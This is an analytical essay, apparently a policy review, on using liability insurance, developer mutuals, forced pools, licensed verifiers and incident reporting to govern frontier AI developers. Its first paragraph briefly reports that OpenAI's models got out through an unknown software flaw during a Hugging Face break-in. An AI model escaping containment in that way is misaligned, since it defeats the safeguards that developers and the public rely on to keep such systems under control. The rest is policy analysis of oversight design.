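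The cheapest proposal is a national database of AI incidents at NIST, the US standards agency. Allen models it on a system that NASA has run for American aviation since 1976. Pilots report near misses, NASA removes their names, and those who report get limited protection from punishment. Companies would report ordinary AI failures voluntarily on similar terms, while Congress would make reporting compulsory for severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff also want regulators to collect this data. Allen argues that AI incidents are easier to share than hacking incidents because a report of a false medical code doesn't help an attacker. That is true of everyday failures, but a detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in could have helped attackers, since OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown software flaw.

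Allen also wants state insurance regulators to agree on how broad AI exclusions should be, map the gaps in cover, and set a deadline for insurers to say whether each policy covers AI. Lloyd's did something similar for cyber risks from 2019. Allen accepts that some insurers would respond by excluding AI. Even so, this looks like the most useful proposal for firms that use AI, because a business that knows it has no cover can buy some or take more care.

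Allen wants Congress to prepare a backstop for catastrophes but delay it until there is enough data to design it. Like Stetler's scheme, it would have layers, with the government paying last. He says the backstop would cost nothing if it was never needed, but this ignores the moral hazard it could create. He is right that Congress should define a catastrophe beforehand, which could help avoid disputes like the one between Merck and its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to the NotPetya cyberattack. They settled only in January 2024, more than six years after the attack.

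The last proposal is for governments to license private organisations to check AI systems against safety standards. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that allows up to five such verifiers in a voluntary pilot from July 2027, and courts will give their findings some weight in lawsuits. A bill in Ohio would go further and presume that a company with a verified system isn't liable for the harms the verifier checked for. Weil and Arnold's warning about safe harbours applies here, and the company's insurer would also have less reason to care about safety.

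A draft federal bill published in June would apply the idea to frontier developers. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire a licensed verifier within a year and have it check them every six months, with access to unredacted material. Insurers could use the verifier's findings to price or refuse a policy, which would help with the difficulty of judging developers, a problem METR's reviews revealed.

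Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks chose and paid the agencies that gave good ratings to bad mortgage investments before 2008. Allen replies that the verifiers would need a government licence and that the Connecticut and Ohio measures bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Neither rule would stop a developer from choosing the most lenient licensed verifier. An insurer has less reason to choose a lenient one, because it pays, up to its policy limit, if the verifier misses something.

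## Who should own, supervise and compel an AI insurer?

An insurer has little leverage over a frontier developer that can go uninsured or buy cover from its own subsidiary. Trout therefore ends his 2025 paper with two versions of a law requiring developers to buy insurance, only one of which he thinks is worth passing.

### A broad mandate and a narrow one

The broad mandate would apply to companies that use AI as well as those that build it, and to many kinds of harm, most of them small. Policies would have limits of around $100 million. Insurers could exclude any risk they chose, and companies could use any insurer, including a captive.

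Trout doubts that there would be too few insurers to meet this mandate. Insurers that specialise in unusual risks would compete for the business. Others would exclude AI from their ordinary policies and sell cover for it separately, which would at least show businesses what they had and hadn't insured. But Trout expects these insurers to undercut one another and learn about the risk only as claims come in. They would also have many customers and spend little on monitoring each one. They would exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it. If it didn't, catastrophe would be one danger among many in a fairly small policy, and an insider told Trout that the job of studying it might land on "someone's already crowded desk".

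The narrow mandate would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and to catastrophes named in the law. Trout's examples include failures of critical infrastructure, harm from chemical or biological weapons, and AI agents failing across the economy. Each developer would need at least $2 billion of cover. OpenAI's reported $300 million policy would meet 15 percent of that. Insurers couldn't exclude the named catastrophes, and they would need a high rating for financial strength, because a weak insurer could win customers by undercharging them and then fail to pay. Developers couldn't meet the requirement with a captive, which is an insurer owned by the company it insures.

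European politicians have leaned towards the broad version. In 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to make insurance compulsory for operators of high-risk AI systems. Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, argue more cautiously that a duty to insure makes sense only where an activity could cause serious damage and bankrupt whoever is responsible. One of their examples is a restaurant's robot waiter that collapses and spills food on a customer, burning her and ruining her dress. The restaurant may want insurance against that, but by their test the state would usually have no reason to require it.

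A start-up that trains frontier models easily passes the test. Alphabet is a harder case, because it could pay $2 billion without much trouble. Trout would include it anyway, since his main worries are the race for market share and founders' overconfidence, and wealth doesn't prevent either. His argument works only if the insurer understands the danger better than Alphabet does, which nobody has shown. The practical argument for including Alphabet is stronger, because a shared insurer with only five possible members needs the richest ones.

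### What a captive would change

Suppose Alphabet's captive insurer sells Google DeepMind a $2 billion policy. If a disaster happens, Alphabet pays $2 billion, as it would have without the policy. The policy gives nobody outside the company more reason to inspect its models. Trout points out that letting developers show they have enough assets, instead of buying insurance, would have the same result. He also expects that once the richest companies had insured themselves, smaller developers would struggle to find cover.

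An outright ban may be stricter than necessary, though. Captives can buy reinsurance directly, and a captive that passed on 90 percent of the risk would put $1.8 billion of outsiders' money at stake. The law could count only the share of the risk that outsiders hold. But reinsurers tend to leave inspection to the insurer they back, which here would be the developer's own subsidiary.

### Why there would probably be one insurer

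Trout expects commercial insurers to stop selling coverage at around $500 million per developer, so a $2 billion requirement would leave a gap. He proposes that the government encourage developers to set up a mutual, as the nuclear operators did. If the developers fail to agree, he says, the government should threaten to create a joint underwriting association, a pool that the state requires insurers to join. Either body would probably have the market to itself, since few insurers would build the expertise for a handful of customers.

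Trout prefers the mutual because it would return any surplus to its members and could borrow engineers from them. He expects the pool to charge more and do less to prevent losses, but thinks it would still be the second-best choice. He notes that nearly all the best-known successes of insurers as regulators involve mutuals. One reason is that problems are harder to hide from people in the same business.

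Insurers could probably afford a forced pool. If 23 joined, as many as belonged to American Nuclear Insurers in 2019, each would carry about $87 million of a $2 billion policy. Five such policies would expose each insurer to $435 million in the worst case. However, insurers that joined unwillingly would have little enthusiasm for studying AI, and if the pool charged too little, they would probably recover the loss from their other customers. The nuclear precedent for compulsion is also weaker than Trout suggests, because insurers had offered to cover reactors a year before Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act.

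### A mutual with five members

If a mutual split its losses equally among five members, each would bear only a fifth of the insured harm it caused, a milder form of the problem in Germany's accident insurance associations. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $8 million a year and halves a 1 percent yearly chance of a $2 billion loss. It would reduce expected losses by $10 million a year, so a developer that bore the whole loss would buy it. A member of the mutual would save only $2 million of that, so it would not buy the safeguard.

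The mutual can fix this by requiring all five members to install the safeguard. Each would pay $8 million and save $2 million on its own risk and $8 million on the other four members' risks, so each would come out $2 million ahead and should vote for the rule. Members have little reason to check whether the others comply when there are thousands of them, as in Germany, but here each would have $400 million at stake in each rival's conduct.

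Real developers differ in size, however. If members paid in proportion to revenue, a company with 45 percent of the group's revenue would bear $900 million of a $2 billion loss that it caused, while a start-up with 5 percent would bear $100 million if it caused the same loss. Trout thinks start-ups under pressure from investors are the most likely to cut corners, so the members that most need an incentive to be careful would have the weakest one. The mutual could charge start-ups more for the risk, but its larger members would then be setting their rivals' costs.

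Five members are also too few to spread risk well. If each has an independent 1 percent chance a year of a full $2 billion loss, each member would owe $20 million a year on average, but $400 million in a year with one loss. If the mutual charged each member $160 million a year, the middle of the price range that Trout heard from insurers, it would need two and a half years without a loss to save enough for one claim. Until then the members would have to put up capital or buy reinsurance. Large developers could afford this. But if the disaster also turned the public or investors against AI, all the members would have to find the money when it was hardest to raise.

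The mutual would also have little reason to require safeguards against losses above its policy limit. For example, a safeguard might cost $30 million a year and halve a 1 percent annual chance of a $20 billion disaster. It would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year but save the mutual only $10 million, because the policy pays no more than $2 billion. The members would vote it down unless they expected to pay the rest of the damages themselves. This is roughly what happened in Germany, where the associations paid capped benefits and a public supervisor wanted more safety than the cost of those benefits justified.

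### Who would supervise it

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that a government could oversee AI insurers without understanding AI. The government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers were solvent and dealt honestly with customers, while the insurers judged the models. The idea is attractive because governments already know how to supervise insurers.

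The German record suggests that checking a mutual's finances isn't enough. The associations billed their members for whatever they had spent, so a financial check would have found nothing wrong. But they were unwilling to charge dangerous workplaces more, and the Imperial Insurance Office spent years pushing them to do it. The Office could do this because it had their accident records and understood them.

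American state insurance commissioners would be poorly placed to do the same for AI. According to CSIS, they monitor solvency and consumer protection and don't generally direct which risks insurers take on. Their national association's 2023 guidance on AI concerns insurers' own use of the technology. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, would know more about AI. The draft federal bill from June 2026 would have written the center into law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A supervisor with access to both the mutual's accounts and the center's test results could tell whether the mutual lacked evidence for a rule or simply didn't want it.

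### What Swiss building insurers show

Trout's evidence that a single insurer prevents more losses includes a 2007 study of Swiss housing insurance by the economist Gebhard Kirchgässner. State monopolies insure homes in 19 cantons, and private insurers compete in the other seven. An earlier comparison, *The Limits of Competition* (1996), found that the monopolies charged 70 percent less for a very similar product, spent substantially more on fire prevention and had much lower damage rates. Private insurers charged more partly because they spent more on sales and administration.

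Jametti and von Ungern-Sternberg (2003) later estimated that the public insurers were about 20 percent more cost-efficient, which alone can't explain a 70 percent price gap. If both figures are right, claims in the monopoly cantons would have to be more than 60 percent lower. Fire prevention could account for some of that difference, but the cantons may also differ in their buildings or their weather. A before-and-after study could separate these causes better than a comparison of places that have long had different systems.

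The monopolies in the study are public, so the result supports a state insurer more directly than a developers' mutual. *State Intervention on the Market for Natural Damage Insurance in Europe* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 2003) examines property insurance in five countries and recommends that public monopolies play an important role in covering natural disasters, partly because they have a strong incentive to help prevent damage.

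Trout is harsher on public schemes, and expects the worst moral hazard from national compensation funds. The American fund for oil spills, for example, gets most of its money from a fixed tax per barrel, which is the same for careful and careless companies. That problem comes from the flat tax rather than from public ownership, and the Swiss insurers show that a public body can spend heavily on prevention. A public AI insurer deserves more attention than Trout gives it. Its main weakness would be that a government trying to keep its AI industry ahead of China's might press it to keep premiums low and conditions light.

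### Rivals who write one another's rules

In a developers' mutual, competitors would agree on what each must do before releasing a product. Antitrust law rightly treats such agreements as suspect. If the members required every developer to spend $200 million on tests before each release, the largest could pay easily, but a newcomer might have to give up. Because cover would be compulsory, refusing to insure a newcomer would amount to banning it.

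In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued four American developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI), claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Public statements are weak evidence of a deal, and the suit may fail. A mutual's rulebook would be stronger evidence because it is a written agreement.

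Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Most antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust*, published in November, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for sharing test methods, but it seems a weak defence for a body that can keep a competitor off the market.

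Existing law offers two partial protections from antitrust claims. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts the business of insurance from much of federal antitrust law where states regulate it, but it doesn't protect boycotts, and a refusal to cover a rival could look like one. A state can also authorise private groups to restrict competition if it supervises them. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the US Supreme Court denied immunity to a state board that had told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, because practising dentists controlled the board and the state didn't actively supervise it.

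The same public supervisor could make the mutual stricter when its members are too lenient and stop them from using safety rules against competitors. Without a supervisor, the mutual would be open to lawsuits and probably timid. A forced pool has less of this problem because the developers wouldn't be agreeing on anything. The insurers would agree on terms, but for a product in which none of them competes.

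Confidentiality is harder to solve by law. Nuclear engineers can inspect other utilities' plants partly because most utilities don't compete for the same customers. An engineer on loan from OpenAI who reviewed Anthropic's safeguards would see information that Anthropic has withheld even from readers of METR's reports. The mutual would probably need its own permanent staff, and would then lose some of the advantage of borrowing experts.

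### Sharing the bill without an insurer

Developers could also bear one another's losses without setting up an insurer. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making frontier companies collectively liable for catastrophic damages so that they watch one another. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (2025) is a shorter version of the paper.

Suppose a developer with $8 billion causes a $20 billion disaster. If it pays first and four rivals split the rest equally, each rival owes $3 billion. A safeguard that halved the damage would save each rival $2.5 billion but save the developer nothing, since it would lose all $8 billion either way. The rivals would therefore have a strong reason to insist on the safeguard. Unlike an insurer, though, they couldn't inspect the developer or refuse to cover it. They could only complain or ask for a contract that gave them those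 rights, and such a contract would raise the same antitrust questions as a mutual.

This arrangement is easier to combine with insurance than to use in its place. The developer's policy could pay the first layer of losses, and rival developers could pay any losses above its limit, much as reactor operators do under the Price-Anderson Act. Weil suggests the arrangement for losses too large to insure.

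### Who hires the tester

Some proposals would have someone other than an insurer check developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies certify developers under government oversight. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection would give developers a reason to join without compulsion, but it would also weaken their reason to prevent such misuse, which is one of the likelier routes to a catastrophe.

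The designs differ mainly in who picks the checker and who pays for its mistakes:

| Who checks the developer | Who chooses the checker | Who loses money if it misses a danger |
|---|---|---|
| A commercial insurer under the broad mandate | The developer | The insurer, up to about $100 million |
| A captive | The developer | The developer |
| A developers' mutual | The developers together | All the members |
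| A forced pool | The law | The insurers in the pool |
| A licensed verifier | The developer, from an approved list | Nobody directly, though the verifier could lose its licence |
| A testing institute that insurers fund | The insurers | Insurers that pay for the harm |

Supporters of licensed verifiers often cite Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark people widely trust even though manufacturers now choose and pay it to test their products. Weil replies that it began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who needed honest tests because they paid when buildings burned. Weil thinks the current arrangement works because the people who buy a toaster are the ones it might burn. Customers of an AI developer have less reason to care about a model that attacks somebody else.

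The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety is a better precedent for protecting outsiders. Car insurers fund it, and its ratings cover how well a car avoids hitting pedestrians, who have no say in which car the driver buys. A carmaker can't choose a more lenient tester. The insurers share the cost, so none of them loses by funding research that helps the others.

Something similar for AI might not need a mandate. Cyber insurers pay when someone uses an AI model to attack one of their customers, whether or not the developer has insurance, so they have a reason to fund testing. Half a percent of their premiums would give a testing institute $50 million for every $10 billion they collected. Insurers that exclude AI losses, however, would have no reason to contribute. The institute could test released models well, much as a car-testing institute can buy a car from a dealer and crash it. But it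 would need developers' cooperation or a legal right of access to test the models they run internally or check how they store their weights.

Weil accepts that insurers aren't suitable judges of the most extreme risks. When a disaster would cost far more than an insurer could pay, the insurer has no more at stake than an auditor who charges a fee. Weil would therefore require insurers to publish their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight for the dangers that premiums don't reflect.

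### Would private rules weaken public ones?

If insurers seemed to be handling AI safety well, governments might not hire people who understand it. Trout cites Anton Leicht's 2025 article *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* as an example of this worry and accepts that it is serious. He replies that private regulation often depends on the threat of government action, as it did at American nuclear plants. He also argues that insurers can try out rules that governments later adopt, as with airbags.

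CSIS raises the related objection that insurers are unelected and don't have to consider anything beyond their own losses. It responds that legislation is often impossible to pass or obsolete by the time it passes, and that insurers were the only regulator of corporate cybersecurity to keep pace with the technology. That speed doesn't show that insurers were effective, and Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that cyber insurers did much for security.

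American fire codes could be a model for reducing both problems. Private bodies draft them, including an association that fire insurance underwriters founded in 1896, but a code has no legal force until a state or city adopts it. Insurers then charge according to how well each community enforces its code. An AI insurer could likewise write detailed requirements for a public authority to approve, amend or reject, as already happens with Germany's associations.

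The government would still need its own experts under Weil's proposal, which leaves extreme risks for it to oversee. If it only set minimum coverage and checked solvency, it would have no staff able to oversee those risks. An insurance law could pay for such staff with a small levy on premiums.

Insurers might also lobby against stricter liability, since they would pay more under it. Trout answers that victims' lawyers push for stricter liability, that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of American liability reforms found little sign of insurers' influence. These points are reassuring about ordinary insurers, but less so about a mutual owned by AI developers, which would lobby for the AI industry as well as for itself.

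### What the law already requires

Public regulation has moved faster than the argument that insurers would crowd it out might suggest. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York will impose similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour limit for reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

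These laws would give an AI insurer much of what it needs. Before setting a price, it could check a developer's practices against the developer's published framework and ask for the reports and audits. But none of the three laws makes anyone outside the developer pay for harm, and New York's fines are capped at $1 million for a first violation.

The European Commission has stronger powers than any current insurer. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. A company with $30 billion in revenue could be fined up to $900 million, three times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. But the Commission lacks an insurer's incentive because it loses no money if it wrongly clears a model. Its fines also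 don't compensate victims.

US state AI laws may not last in their present form. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. DLA Piper had warned that the June House draft could also displace three state laws on frontier developers. A federal power to block unsafe models would do more to prevent a catastrophe than an insurer's refusal to cover them, if officials were willing to use that power.

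### Bills on liability, but none on insurance

The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak, and there are few precedents on whether the developer or the user is responsible for what an AI agent does.

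Members of Congress have proposed filling that gap. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Either proposal would increase a liability insurer's potential losses. In contrast, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, considered by the Illinois General Assembly, would shield frontier developers from some liability if they published safety protocols.

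The Future of Life Institute's model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), comes closest to Trout's preferred liability rule. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, which it defines as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or major disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers couldn't use contracts to pass the cost to their customers. If several companies had contributed to the same model, each could owe the full amount, and they would then divide it among themselves. But the bill doesn't require developers to carry insurance, so a start-up that caused a $10 billion disaster would owe the full amount and could pay only what it had.

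The model bill also applies to any model accessible from within the state. That could include a Chinese model whose weights are free to download, although a state would struggle to collect a judgment from its developer. Similarly, an insurance mandate could bind companies that sell in the United States, but a foreign developer that only published its weights could ignore it.

No bill in Congress or a state legislature appears to require frontier developers to carry insurance. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares AI rules up to June 2026, found that modest measures close to what companies already do had become law, while the strictest proposals had failed. A $2 billion insurance requirement that excluded captive insurers would be one of the strict proposals. But states have made insurance compulsory one at a time before. Massachusetts did so for cars in 1927, and every other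 state except New Hampshire eventually followed.

Weil thinks Congress could act by amending the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the successor to the June draft, which would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers. If the amendment only added "and carry liability insurance", developers could satisfy it with small policies, wide exclusions or their own captive insurers, so it would amount to Trout's broad mandate. For the narrow mandate, Congress would have to decide how much cover to require, which disasters it must include, who may sell it and which agency supervises the seller.
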